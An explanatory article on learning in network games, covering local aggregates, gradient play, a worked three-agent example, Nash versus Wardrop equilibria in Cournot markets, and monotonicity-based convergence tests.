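# Learning in network games when each agent knows only its own strategy and a sensed local aggregate

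## What is a network game, and what is a local aggregate?

A network game is a mathematical model of a group of decision makers whose choices affect one another. Each decision maker, or agent, chooses a strategy, such as a price, a quantity to produce or a number of hours to work. The agent tries to minimise a cost that depends on its own strategy and on those of certain other agents. The network represents which agents affect which, and how strongly. Economists have used these models to study public goods, crime, peer effects among students and competition between firms, and control engineers apply them to electricity pricing and wireless networks. Many economists have agents maximise a payoff instead, which is equivalent to minimising the negative of that payoff.

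An agent in such a system seldom knows the network, but it often has a single signal that combines what its neighbours are doing. Much recent work is on how well an agent can do using only that signal and its own strategy.

Al Taha, Rokade and Parise (2023), in *Gradient Dynamics in Linear Quadratic Network Games with Time-Varying Connectivity*, give an everyday case. N sellers in an online market each set a price every day. Suppose that one sells phones and another sells phone cases. A shopper who wants both looks at both prices, so a dearer phone loses the case seller some customers, while the price of garden hoses makes no difference to it. In the model, one customer's demand for product i is

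d_i = d̄_i − η · (s_i + (α/N) · Σ_j A_ij s_j)

where s_i is the price of product i and d̄_i is the most the customer would ever want of it. The number η measures sensitivity to price, α sets how much the other prices count, and A_ij equals 1 if the customer might buy products i and j together and 0 if not. A seller's profit is its price times its demand (the model leaves out production costs), and its cost is that profit with a minus sign. The other sellers' prices enter only through the sum. The case seller could work out its demand from that one number without learning a single price behind it. The sum is the case seller's local aggregate, and the phone seller has a different one.

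### Each agent has its own sum

Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, state the general definition. There are N agents. Agent i picks a strategy s_i, which may be a single number or a list of n numbers, from an allowed set S_i; a seller's allowed set might exclude negative prices. The list of everyone's strategies, s = (s_1, …, s_N), is the strategy profile. The weight G_ij, which is zero or positive, measures how much agent j's strategy influences agent i's cost. The network is directed, meaning that G_ij and G_ji can differ: the price of a phone may matter a great deal to the case seller and the price of a case hardly at all to the phone seller. No agent is its own neighbour, so G_ii = 0, and agent i's neighbours are the agents j for which G_ij is above zero. The local aggregate of agent i is then

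z_i = G_i1 s_1 + G_i2 s_2 + … + G_iN s_N

and its cost has the form J_i(s_i, z_i).

This form is restrictive. If an agent has two neighbours of equal weight, then for a given strategy of its own, its cost must be the same whether they play 1 and 3 or 2 and 2. Parise and Ozdaglar point out that some contest games do not have this form, because an agent's cost depends on each rival's strategy separately.

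The best-studied family has linear quadratic costs. With single-number strategies a typical cost is

J_i = ½s_i² + (K_i z_i − a_i) s_i

where a_i is what the agent would choose if it had no neighbours. When K_i is positive, the agent does best to lower its strategy as its neighbours raise theirs, and economists call the strategies substitutes. Private contributions to a public good behave this way. When K_i is negative the strategies are complements, as when students work harder because their friends do. The labels apply to strategies and not to products. Phones and cases are complements in a shop, yet their prices are strategic substitutes in the sellers' game: a seller's best price is d̄_i/(2η) minus half of (α/N) · Σ_j A_ij s_j, so it falls as related prices rise.

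An aggregative game is simpler because all agents face the same sum or average of everyone's strategies. The standard example, which *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs* (2016) also uses, is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the market price depends on the total quantity sold. Publishing that total would inform every firm. A network game can have as many different sums as there are agents, so no single statistic could inform every agent. If every pair of agents has the same weight, z_i is the total of everyone else's strategies, and the network game is also aggregative.

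Usage varies. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) calls a five-player game in which each player responds to its own weighted sum an "aggregative game over a directed network", but it is a network game as defined above.

Reinhard Selten introduced aggregative games in a 1970 monograph on the pricing policy of firms with several products. Interest in agent-specific sums came later, and Parise and Ozdaglar single out two papers as seminal. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player*, studied linear quadratic games in which each player chooses an effort level. They split players' influence on one another into a part that is the same for every pair and a local part that follows a network. They proved that when the local part is weak enough, each player's effort at equilibrium is proportional to its Bonacich centrality, a measure from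 sociology that counts the paths starting at a player and gives longer paths less weight.

Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, extended the analysis to strong effects, mainly among substitutes. They found that the lowest eigenvalue of the network matrix, which measures how much the network amplifies agents' reactions to one another, governs whether there is one equilibrium or several. In their example of four agents on a line, each agent would choose 1 if alone and cuts back by δ for every unit its neighbours provide. Below δ ≈ 0.618 there is one equilibrium, and all four agents are active in it. Between 0.618 and 1 there are two more, one for each end of the line, in which the agent at that end plays 1 and its neighbour plays 0.

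### Equilibrium and gradient play

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no agent can lower its cost by changing its own strategy alone. Each agent is playing a best response, which is an allowed strategy with the lowest cost given its local aggregate. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, some agents may still be able to lower their cost by changing strategy alone, but none by more than ε. Neither definition implies that the outcome is good for the group.

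Computing an equilibrium directly requires knowing every agent's cost function, and can be very hard even then. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to study learning, in which agents with limited information and computing power play repeatedly and adjust their strategies.

Gradient play is one of the simplest ways to adjust. The gradient of J_i with respect to s_i measures how fast agent i's cost rises as it raises its own strategy while the others stay put. If the gradient is positive, the agent should come down a little, and if negative, go up. In symbols, each agent repeatedly replaces s_i with

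Π_i[ s_i − τ · ∇_i J_i ]

where ∇_i J_i is this gradient and the step size τ is a small positive number. The symbol Π_i stands for projection onto the allowed set: if the step lands outside S_i, the agent moves to the nearest point inside. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, mention a student who can study for no less than zero and no more than twenty-four hours a day. If a step came out at 26 hours, projection would return it to 24.

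All agents take such steps at the same time, so it helps to collect their gradients into one long vector, the stacked gradient F(s). Al Taha and colleagues call this vector the game Jacobian, and other authors call it the pseudo-gradient. Each agent can compute its own entry from its strategy, its cost function and z_i. Whether the agents' strategies converge depends on the step size and on how strongly the agents affect one another.

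### A three-agent example

Put agents 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with agent 2 in the middle. Every link has weight 1, strategies can be any real number, and each agent has the cost

J_i = ½s_i² − s_i(1 + 0.25·z_i)

The local aggregates are z_1 = s_2, z_2 = s_1 + s_3 and z_3 = s_2. Each agent wants to choose 1 plus a quarter of the sum of its neighbours' strategies, so the strategies are complements.

Agent i's gradient is s_i − 1 − 0.25·z_i. Because each cost is a simple bowl shape in the agent's own strategy, its lowest point is where the gradient is zero, and an equilibrium must satisfy

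- s_1 = 1 + 0.25·s_2
- s_2 = 1 + 0.25·(s_1 + s_3)
- s_3 = 1 + 0.25·s_2

The first and third equations give s_1 = s_3. The second then becomes s_2 = 1 + 0.5·s_1 = 1.5 + 0.125·s_2, so s_2 = 1.5/0.875 = 12/7, and s_1 = s_3 = 1 + 3/7 = 10/7. The only Nash equilibrium is (10/7, 12/7, 10/7), or about (1.43, 1.71, 1.43). Bramoullé and Kranton describe this method for unconstrained games in general, where an equilibrium is the solution of a system of linear equations.

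Agent 1's cost at the equilibrium is −50/49, about −1.02. If it went back to playing 1 while the others kept their strategies, its cost would rise to about −0.93. At the profile (1, 1, 1), agent 2's best response is 1.5, which would lower its cost by 0.125. Agents 1 and 3 each have a best response of 1.25, which would lower their costs by about 0.03. So (1, 1, 1) is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.125 and for no smaller value.

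By the result of Ballester and colleagues, the equilibrium strategies with these numbers equal the Bonacich centralities. Agent 2's value is the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + …, whose terms are its own starting point, the effect of its two neighbours, the effect it has on itself through them, and the effects along longer paths. Agents that share no link also influence each other. If agent 3 wanted 0 instead of 1 when alone, the equilibrium would become (19/14, 10/7, 5/14), and agent 1's strategy would drop from about 1.43 to 1.36 even though agent 3 does not appear in agent 1's cost.

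When strategies are limited, an equilibrium need not have zero gradients. Suppose that no agent may go above 1.5. Agent 2 then stops at 1.5, and agents 1 and 3 settle at 1.375. Agent 2's gradient is still negative, so it would go higher if the limit allowed.

In the example, z_i is the plain sum of the neighbours' strategies. Al Taha and colleagues, among others, divide this sum by the number of agents, N, so that it doesn't grow with the population. In their notation, the same game has α = 0.75, since 0.75/3 = 0.25.

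### The network of effects and the network of messages

The line in the example shows whose strategy enters whose cost, but agents 1 and 2 may never communicate. *The END* (Bianchi and Grammatico, 2022) uses separate graphs for these two relationships. The interference graph has a link from one agent to another when the first agent's strategy appears in the second's cost, and the communication graph has one when the first agent can send information to the second.

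Authors use the word "network" both for the interference graph, which shows whose strategies affect whose costs, and for the communication graph, which shows who can exchange messages, so the two are easy to confuse. In *Networked Aggregative Games with Linear Convergence* (2021), every player's cost depends on the same average of all strategies, so the effects are not local and the network only determines who can exchange messages. The game in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* has a similar name, but its network determines whose strategies affect each player's cost. Some earlier algorithms assumed that the two graphs were identical. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking By Gossip in Games on Graphs* (2016) drops that assumption and allows a communication graph that may contain only some of the interference links, as long as it keeps a certain minimum set of them.

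The graph of who affects whom can differ greatly from the graph of who communicates with whom. The phone seller affects the case seller through shoppers, even if the two firms have never been in contact. An agent that senses its local aggregate needs no communication graph, because the effect itself carries the information. But if agents had to rely on messages, and the only channel in the three-agent example ran between agents 1 and 3, both would still depend on agent 2's strategy without any way to learn about it.

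### Four levels of information

What an agent can observe determines which learning methods it can use. At the equilibrium, agent 2 in the example could be in any of four positions.

| Level of information | What agent 2 has to go on |
|---|---|
| Full profile | All three strategies: 10/7, 12/7 and 10/7 |
| Sensed aggregate | Its own strategy, 12/7, and the sum 20/7 |
| Aggregate estimated from messages | Its own strategy and an estimate of 20/7, which it corrects as messages arrive |
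| Payoff alone | Its own strategy and its cost, −72/49 |

Theory usually starts by assuming that each agent sees the full strategy profile. Li and colleagues call the strongest version of this assumption perfect global feedback, in which every agent sees all past actions and payoffs. They consider it of limited use in large systems because agents can rarely get such data. They also define local feedback, in which an agent sees its neighbours' actions and payoffs. A sensed aggregate gives an agent less information than local feedback, since agent 2 cannot tell from its aggregate of 20/7 how much came from agent 1 and how much from agent 3.

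The local aggregate can still be enough for agents to reach equilibrium. In *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026), agents who do not know the network treat their aggregate as a constant plus noise and respond to its average. They reach the same equilibrium as agents who know the whole interaction matrix.

At the third level, the agent knows the formula for its cost but cannot evaluate it, because it observes neither the other strategies nor their sum. Researchers call this partial-decision information. *Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information over directed communication networks* (2020) describes the usual remedy, in which each agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's strategy and corrects these estimates with what its neighbours send. Bianchi and Grammatico object that this is impractical in large networks,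 particularly when an agent's cost depends on only a few of the others. Aggregative games avoid this problem because each agent only has to estimate the common aggregate. *Distributed equilibrium seeking in aggregative games* (2025) presents a recent method of this kind, in which agents share tentative strategies with their neighbours only.

An agent at the last level observes only the cost it incurred. In the example, this would hardly be a handicap if the agent knew its own cost formula, since it could work backwards from −72/49 to 20/7. The problem is harder for an agent that does not know the formula and has to find by trial which direction lowers its cost. *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in Non-Monotone Games with Quadratic Costs* (2025) comes close to this case because each player samples its own objective at four randomly perturbed points and estimates gradients from the differences.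 However, the players also receive sums of one another's values, so they have somewhat more information than their own payoffs.

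## What must an agent know to take one gradient step?

Suppose that agent i plays s_i and senses the local aggregate z_i. If it moved to a nearby strategy y while its neighbours stayed put, its cost would be roughly

J_i(s_i, z_i) + ∇_i J_i(s_i, z_i) · (y − s_i)

This straight-line approximation gets worse as y moves away from s_i. The agent therefore adds a penalty for distance, ‖y − s_i‖²/(2τ), and picks the allowed y with the smallest total. Completing the square turns that total into ‖y − (s_i − τ·∇_i J_i(s_i, z_i))‖²/(2τ) plus a constant that does not depend on y. The best choice is the allowed strategy nearest to s_i − τ·∇_i J_i(s_i, z_i), which gives the update rule of gradient play:

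s_i ← Π_i[ s_i − τ · ∇_i J_i(s_i, z_i) ]

A smaller τ makes the penalty heavier and the step shorter.

### Why the aggregate can replace the full profile

The other agents' strategies enter this rule only through z_i, so any two strategy profiles with the same s_i and z_i give agent i the same gradient and the same step. Suppose agent 2 in the three-agent example plays 1 and its neighbours play 0 and 3. Its aggregate is 3, its gradient is 1 − 1 − 0.25·3 = −0.75, and with τ = 0.5 it moves to 1.375. It would make the same move if both neighbours played 1.5.

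| The agent needs | The agent does not need |
|---|---|
| Its current strategy s_i | The other agents' strategies |
| Its own cost function and allowed set | The other agents' cost functions and allowed sets |
| Its local aggregate z_i | The network, or even who its neighbours are |
| A step size τ | The number of agents |

Al Taha, Rokade and Parise (2024) make the same point in *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations* for a network that changes every round. An agent needs to know its current strategy and the aggregate it senses, but not the network or the full strategy profile. When costs are linear quadratic, an agent needs only a few parameters to know its cost function. In the three-agent example, these are the strategy each agent would choose alone, which is 1, and the factor 0.25.

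An agent doesn't even need to know all of its own cost function. If a neighbour's noise bothers agent i by the same amount whatever agent i does, the noise adds a term to J_i that depends only on z_i. The derivative of this term with respect to s_i is zero, so it doesn't affect the gradient step.

An agent can easily use a given step size but may find it hard to choose a safe one. Belgioioso and Grammatico (2020), in *Semi-decentralized generalized Nash equilibrium seeking in monotone aggregative games*, object that many algorithms base the step size on properties of the whole game, which individual agents would not know in practice.

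Sensing a local aggregate saves more information as the population grows. When each strategy is a list of n numbers, so is the local aggregate, however many neighbours the agent has. If agents must instead estimate every other agent's strategy, as in *Dynamic Nash Equilibrium Seeking for a Class of Nonlinear Uncertain Multi-agent Systems* (2025), N agents together store N² numbers even when each strategy is a single number. That is nine numbers for three agents and a million for a thousand.

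With the same information, an agent could compute its best response and play it immediately. In the example, agent i's best response is 1 + 0.25·z_i, and a gradient step moves the agent a fraction τ of the way there. For more complicated cost functions, finding the best response means solving a minimisation problem every round, whereas a gradient step requires only one evaluation of the gradient.

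An agent can tell from its own information whether it is playing a best response. Al Taha and colleagues assume that each cost is convex in the agent's own strategy, so any local minimum is also a global one. The update therefore leaves the agent's strategy unchanged exactly when that strategy is a best response to the current aggregate. But the agent cannot tell whether the others are also playing best responses. At the profile (1.25, 1, 1.25), agents 1 and 3 have zero gradients and no reason to move, while agent 2's best response is 1.625. Agents 1 and 3 learn that agent 2 was not satisfied a round later, when it has moved and their aggregates change.

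*Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) adds a stopping rule to the same step. Players maximise payoffs, and a player moves only if the slope of its payoff exceeds 2c/w in absolute value, where c is a fixed positive number and w is the width of the widest strategy range of any player. If payoffs are concave, a player who stays put under this rule could gain at most 2c by moving. To apply the rule, a player must also know w, which depends on the other players' ranges.

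### Three rounds of the example

Let all three agents start at 0 and use τ = 0.5. Agents 1 and 3 are in the same position, so they always make the same move.

| Round | Aggregate of agents 1 and 3 | Their gradient | Their new strategy | Aggregate of agent 2 | Its gradient | Its new strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.625 | 0.8125 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.875 |
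| 3 | 0.875 | −0.406 | 1.016 | 1.625 | −0.531 | 1.141 |

The profile goes from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), then to (0.8125, 0.875, 0.8125) and (1.016, 1.141, 1.016). The equilibrium is about (1.43, 1.71, 1.43), so the agents cover roughly two thirds of the distance in three rounds. All three make the same move in the first round because every neighbour's strategy is still 0. In the second round, agent 2 moves further than the others because it senses two neighbours and they each sense one.

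Agent 1 never observes agent 3, but agent 3's behaviour affects it through agent 2. Suppose again that agent 3 would choose 0 instead of 1 if it were alone. Agent 3 then stays at 0 in the first round. Agent 2 senses a smaller sum in the second round and moves only to 0.8125, and in the third round agent 1 moves to 1.008 instead of 1.016. The effect travels one link per round, and agent 1 responds to it without knowing that it began with agent 3.

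### Sales in place of the aggregate

An agent may not need to sense the aggregate itself if it observes something else that determines its gradient. The sellers in the online market studied by Al Taha and colleagues have such a signal in their sales. With M customers a day, seller i's total sales d_i are M times the demand of a single customer, with A_ij now the share of customers who might buy products i and j together. The seller's cost is −s_i·d_i. Its own price affects this cost both directly and through sales, which fall by ηM for each unit that the price rises. By the product rule, the gradient is

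∇_i J_i = −d_i + ηM·s_i

The formula no longer contains the other sellers' prices because d_i already includes their whole effect. Al Taha and colleagues say that the seller needs only the number of customers and the quantity it sold the day before. The formula also contains the price sensitivity η, which they count among the parameters of the seller's own cost. Strictly, the seller needs only the product ηM, rather than each factor separately. This product is the number of sales it would lose by raising its price by one unit.

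A seller cannot tell from its sales alone whether to raise or cut its price. For example, a seller that charges 4 and sells 500 units to 100 customers, with η = 1, has a gradient of −500 + 100·4 = −100, so it should raise its price. A small increase would earn more on the 500 units than it would lose through reduced sales. If the seller wrongly believed that it had 200 customers, it would compute −500 + 200·4 = 300 and cut its price instead.

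To compute its gradient, an agent that senses the aggregate z_i must also know the maximum demand d̄_i and the weight α of the other prices. The seller needs neither number, because its sales already reflect both of them and the other prices. Al Taha and colleagues simulated the market with 100 customers a day and η = 1. All sellers started from a price of zero and used this formula, and their prices converged to an equilibrium.

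A seller that saw only its revenue could usually calculate the quantity it sold by dividing revenue by price. This fails at a price of zero, because revenue is then zero no matter how much the seller gives away.

### When the aggregate includes the agent's own strategy

Unlike a local aggregate, a seller's sales depend on its own price, and the term ηM·s_i corrects for this. A seller that treated its sales as fixed would omit this term, leaving the gradient −d_i, and would keep raising its price as long as anyone was still buying.

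In a network game, G_ii = 0, so z_i does not change when agent i moves and no correction is necessary. Aggregative games are different because the common signal is usually the total or average of all strategies, including the agent's own. Let σ be the average. Belgioioso and Grammatico split the gradient of a cost J_i(s_i, σ) into two parts:

(slope of J_i in s_i with σ fixed) + (1/N) · (slope of J_i in σ)

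The second part is the agent's effect on its own cost through the average. It includes a factor of 1/N, so the agent must know N to compute it, although N was listed among the things an agent in a network game can do without. If the signal is a total, the factor is 1 and the agent does not need to know N.

If agents leave out the second part and their strategies converge, they converge to a Wardrop equilibrium instead, in which each agent's strategy is its best choice if it treats the aggregate as fixed. The idea is most familiar from road traffic, where a driver picks the quickest route given the current congestion and ignores the delay that one more car causes.

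Cournot competition shows how much this can matter. Let N identical firms each produce a quantity q at a cost of 10q + ½q², and let the market price be 100 − Q, where Q is total output. A firm's cost net of revenue is 10q + ½q² − (100 − Q)q. If the firm remembers that its own output is part of Q, its gradient is

2q + Q − 90

and if it takes Q as fixed, the gradient is

q + Q − 90

Setting each to zero with Q = Nq gives an output of 90/(N+2) per firm at the Nash equilibrium and 90/(N+1) at the Wardrop equilibrium.

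| Firms | Equilibrium | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nash | 22.5 | 55 | 759 |
| 2 | Wardrop | 30 | 40 | 450 |
| 50 | Nash | 1.73 | 13.46 | 4.49 |
| 50 | Wardrop | 1.76 | 11.76 | 1.56 |

Firms that ignore their effect on the price produce more and earn less, but they also need less information. The Wardrop gradient equals 10 + q minus the market price, so a firm can compute it from the price and its own output. To compute the Nash gradient, a firm must also know the slope of the demand curve, which determines how far the price would fall if the firm produced more.

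Two equilibria can have similar strategies but very different payoffs. With fifty firms, the two output levels are only 2% apart, but profit per firm is almost three times as high at the Nash equilibrium. At the Wardrop equilibrium with two firms, either firm could gain 150 by cutting its output from 30 to 20. With fifty, the gain shrinks to 0.52, but that is still a third of the firm's profit.

Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, proved how close the strategies must be when costs depend on the average σ. When each agent's allowed set is separate from the others', their conditions are as follows:

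- The allowed sets are closed and convex, and all of them fit inside one bounded set that does not grow with N.
- Each cost is continuously differentiable. It is also convex in the agent's own strategy, both when the agent counts its effect on the average and when it does not.
- A change in the average changes an agent's cost by at most L₂ times the size of that change, with the same L₂ for all agents and all population sizes.
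- The stacked gradient is strongly monotone with constant μ, either with or without the own-effect terms.

The distance between the two equilibrium profiles is then

‖s_Nash − s_Wardrop‖ ≤ L₂/(μ√N)

Leaving out the own-effect term changes each agent's gradient by at most L₂/N. Over N agents, the squares of these changes add up to at most L₂²/N, so the stacked gradient changes by at most L₂/√N. Under strong monotonicity with constant μ, this moves the equilibrium by at most L₂/(μ√N). Since μ can shrink as agents join, the bound goes to zero only if μ√N grows without limit.

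The fifty firms above do not meet the third condition. In terms of the average, the price is 100 − Nσ, so the same change in the average has a larger effect in a larger market, and no single L₂ works for every N. The Nash and Wardrop outputs still approach each other as N grows, but the theorem doesn't imply this. The condition holds if each new firm brings its own buyers, so that the price is 100 − σ. Each of fifty firms then produces 44.55 at the Nash equilibrium and 45 at the Wardrop equilibrium. If no firm can produce more than 100, then L₂ = 100 and μ = 1. The bound on the distance between the two equilibrium profiles is then about 14.1, and the actual distance is about 3.2.

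Paccagnan and colleagues also show, without assuming monotonicity, that every Wardrop equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 2RL₂/N, where R is the size of the largest allowed strategy. A single agent can shift the average by at most 2R/N, which can change its cost by at most L₂ times that shift. For the fifty firms that bring their own buyers, the formula gives ε = 400, but a firm could gain only about 0.39 by deviating, on a profit of 1,012.5.

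Belgioioso and Grammatico conclude that a Wardrop equilibrium approximates a Nash equilibrium well in large games whose agents do not know the population size. But the two Cournot markets suggest that a small share of the total does not by itself make an agent's own effect negligible. It helps to compare that effect with what the agent stands to earn.

### When one sum is not enough

In contests whose costs do not have the form J_i(s_i, z_i), the aggregate cannot replace the full profile. Sun, Xu and Zhou (2023), in *Effort Discrimination and Curvature of Contest Technology in Conflict Networks*, describe three players who each fight both rivals one on one for prizes of 5, while all three also compete for a prize of 72. In one version, each player must put the same effort into all of its battles, like a company that advertises in traditional media and cannot target particular markets. If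 a player's chance of winning a battle is its share of the total effort there, player 1's expected payoff is

5·x_1/(x_1 + x_2) + 5·x_1/(x_1 + x_3) + 72·x_1/(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) − ½(3x_1)²

where x_i is player i's effort in each battle. Suppose that player 1's effort is 1.3 and its rivals' efforts add up to 4. If both rivals play 2, the slope of player 1's payoff is about 0.39 and it should try harder. If one plays 0 and the other 4, the slope is about −0.74 and it should ease off, partly because it is already certain to beat the idle rival. The same strategy and the same sum call for moves in opposite directions, so no rule based on those two numbers can be right in both cases.

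If the battle for the large prize were the only one, player 1 would need to know only its own effort and the sum of its rivals' efforts, because its chance of winning depends on nothing else. With several battles, it needs one such sum for each. When every battle has two sides, that means one number per rival, so aggregation does not reduce what player 1 must know. *Conflict networks* (Franke and Öztürk, 2015) studies this case, with rivals investing in separate means of attacking each of their neighbours.

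Huremović (2019), in *A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation*, studies similar two-sided contests and lets them end in a draw. Player i chooses an investment s_ij against each rival j, and its expected gain from that contest is

(φ(s_ij) − φ(s_ji)) / (φ(s_ij) + φ(s_ji) + r)

where φ converts investment into fighting strength and a larger r makes a draw more likely. To know whether to invest more against rival j, player i must know s_ji, the amount that j invests against i in particular. Even j's total investment would not be enough. Information may not be the only obstacle, either. Huremović cites experiments in which people playing a simple two-player contest failed to work out their best response even when they knew what their opponent was doing.

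Knowing the aggregate can also be insufficient when agents care about one another's costs. In *Gradient-extrapolation-based distributed mirror descent algorithm for multi-cluster aggregative games* (2026), agents belong to clusters, and each agent's private cost depends on its own strategy and the total of all strategies. To lower its cluster's combined cost, an agent must account for how its strategy affects the other members' costs through the total. It therefore needs the sum of the sensitivities of all members' costs to the total, which it cannot compute from its own cost function.

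An agent needs one more signal when it shares a limit with others. Paccagnan and colleagues consider electric cars that charge through the same transformer, so each car's allowed charging rate depends on how much the others draw. A central operator compares total use with the limit and broadcasts a number λ, which it raises while use is above the limit and lowers, but never below zero, while use is below it. Each agent multiplies λ by the amount of shared capacity it uses per unit of its strategy and adds the result to its gradient. λ works like a price, and a car's owner can respond to it without knowing who else is charging.

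## When do local gradient steps lead to an equilibrium?

A small enough gradient step lowers an agent's cost if its neighbours keep their strategies fixed. In gradient play, all agents update at once, so each agent's step changes the problem the others were solving.

### Equilibrium as an inequality

The usual way to study whether play settles down is to restate Nash equilibrium as a variational inequality. As Parise and Ozdaglar recall, a profile s* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

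F(s*) · (s − s*) ≥ 0 for every allowed profile s

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This requires closed and convex allowed sets, and costs that are smooth and convex in each agent's own strategy. If s differs from s* only in agent i's strategy, the inequality becomes ∇_i J_i · (s_i − s_i*) ≥ 0, so no allowed move by agent i points downhill. With a convex cost, that means agent i has no better strategy. Adding these inequalities over all agents gives back the full one.

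When strategies are unlimited, the inequality holds only if F(s*) = 0. When the three-agent example has a ceiling of 1.5, only agent 2 has a nonzero gradient at equilibrium, equal to −0.1875. The left side of the inequality is then −0.1875·(s_2 − 1.5), which is never negative because s_2 cannot exceed 1.5.

Convergence depends on two properties of the stacked gradient. It is strongly monotone with constant μ > 0 if, for all allowed profiles s and t,

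(F(s) − F(t)) · (s − t) ≥ μ‖s − t‖²

and it is Lipschitz with constant L if

‖F(s) − F(t)‖ ≤ L‖s − t‖

Strong monotonicity means that when the strategy profile moves, the gradients increase along the direction of the move by at least μ per unit of distance. This change makes gradient steps oppose the move. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the gradients can change per unit of distance. For a single agent with cost ½qs², both constants equal q.

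Strong monotonicity also rules out a second equilibrium. If s and t were both equilibria, then F(s)·(t − s) ≥ 0 and F(t)·(s − t) ≥ 0. Adding these gives (F(s) − F(t))·(s − t) ≤ 0, which is possible only if s = t.

### Why small steps converge

Al Taha and colleagues cite a standard result: in a strongly monotone game, gradient play converges from any starting profile if 0 < τ < 2μ/L². The proof is short. Let s be the current profile, s⁺ the next one and s* the equilibrium. The update leaves s* where it is, and projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points. Therefore

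‖s⁺ − s*‖² ≤ ‖(s − s*) − τ(F(s) − F(s*))‖²

= ‖s − s*‖² − 2τ(F(s) − F(s*))·(s − s*) + τ²‖F(s) − F(s*)‖²

≤ (1 − 2τμ + τ²L²)·‖s − s*‖²

The factor in brackets is below 1 exactly when τ is below 2μ/L². Progress towards equilibrium, measured by the term with μ, grows in proportion to τ, while overshooting, measured by the term with L, grows with τ², so progress exceeds overshooting when steps are small.

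For linear quadratic games with positive α, Al Taha and colleagues give formulas for both constants. The formulas use each agent's own curvature, which is the second derivative of its cost with respect to its own strategy. μ is the smallest own curvature minus (α/N)·‖A‖₂, and L is the largest own curvature plus the same amount. The spectral norm ‖A‖₂ is the largest factor by which the network matrix A can lengthen a vector. For three agents on a line, ‖A‖₂ is √2, so if every own curvature is 1 and α/N is 0.25, then μ ≈ 0.646, L ≈ 1.354, and the limit on the step size is about 0.706.

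At τ = 0.5, the bound guarantees that each round shrinks the distance to equilibrium to at most 0.90 of its previous value. The actual factor is 0.68. In the three rounds worked out earlier, the distance falls from 2.65 to 1.79, 1.21 and 0.82. It takes 12 rounds to reach a hundredth of its starting value, although the bound guarantees this only after 45.

The bound is loose here because the example has a potential, a single function whose gradient is the whole stacked gradient:

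U(s) = ½(s_1² + s_2² + s_3²) − (s_1 + s_2 + s_3) − 0.25(s_1s_2 + s_2s_3)

The agents are therefore all descending the same potential function, though none of them knows it, and any step size below 2/L ≈ 1.48 leads to an equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar note that a linear quadratic game has such a potential when K_i G_ij = K_j G_ji, meaning that the two agents in each pair affect each other's gradients equally.

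The bound on the step size τ can also be exact. Suppose agent 1's gradient is s_1 + 3s_2 and agent 2's is s_2 − 3s_1, so agent 1 moves toward −3s_2 and agent 2 moves toward 3s_1. Then μ = 1, L = √10 and the bound is 0.2. Each round multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by exactly 1 − 2τ + 10τ², which is 0.9 at τ = 0.1, 1 at τ = 0.2 and 2.5 at τ = 0.5. If both agents exceeded the bound because it had seemed too cautious in another game, they would move away from the equilibrium in this one.

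### A test on costs and the network

Parise and Ozdaglar give a simpler test than computing μ from the whole game:

κ₁ − κ₂·w(G) > 0

Here κ₁ is the smallest own curvature of any agent, κ₂ is the fastest rate at which any agent's gradient changes with its local aggregate, and w(G) is a number that summarises the network. An agent's own curvature must outweigh its neighbours' influence, scaled by the network. Parise and Ozdaglar consider three choices of w(G):

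- the spectral norm ‖G‖₂;
- the infinity norm ‖G‖∞, which is the largest row sum of G, or the greatest total weight that any one agent's neighbours have on it;
- the size of the minimum eigenvalue of G, which they use for symmetric networks only.

Their examples with four agents and links of weight 1 show how much these can differ.

| Network | Spectral norm | Infinity norm | Size of minimum eigenvalue |
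|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affects everyone | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ring with links in both directions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Directed, two neighbours per agent | 2.29 | 2 | not used |
| One agent affects the other three | 1.73 | 1 | not used |

With N agents, the spectral norm is N − 1 for the first network and √(N − 1) for the last, so both eventually fail the spectral test as N grows. The absolute value of the first network's minimum eigenvalue stays at 1, as does the last network's infinity norm.

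A game that passes the **spectral-norm test** is strongly monotone, so gradient play converges if its steps are small enough. Parise and Ozdaglar also prove that best-response play converges, whether agents update simultaneously, in turn or in continuous time. On symmetric networks, this test is never stricter than the infinity-norm test.

The infinity-norm test is useful for directed networks in which a few agents influence many others. Parise and Ozdaglar describe a network with a "trend setter", whose spectral norm is 1.74 and whose infinity norm is 1.2. When each agent's own curvature is 1, the spectral test guarantees a unique equilibrium for couplings up to 0.57, and the infinity-norm test extends this to 0.83. Passing the infinity-norm test implies that all three kinds of best-response play converge, but it does not imply strong monotonicity.

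**Minimum eigenvalue.** This is the least demanding test on symmetric networks, but it requires strategic substitutes. If all agents react to their aggregates in the same way, passing it implies strong monotonicity, so gradient play with small steps converges, though best-response play may not. Suppose that four agents all affect one another, each with the cost ½s_i² − s_i(1 − 0.5·z_i), and that strategies cannot be negative. The spectral test gives 1 − 0.5·3 = −0.5 and fails, while the minimum-eigenvalue test gives 0.5 and passes. At equilibrium each agent plays 0.4. If all start at 0 and play best responses simultaneously, they alternate between 1 and 0 forever. With gradient steps of τ = 0.5, they move from 0 to 0.5, 0.375 and then 0.406, approaching 0.4.

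If agents react with different strengths, the minimum-eigenvalue test still guarantees a unique equilibrium when each strategy is a single number, but strong monotonicity can fail. For this case, Parise and Ozdaglar prove only that continuous best-response play converges when it starts near the equilibrium, and only for certain cost functions.

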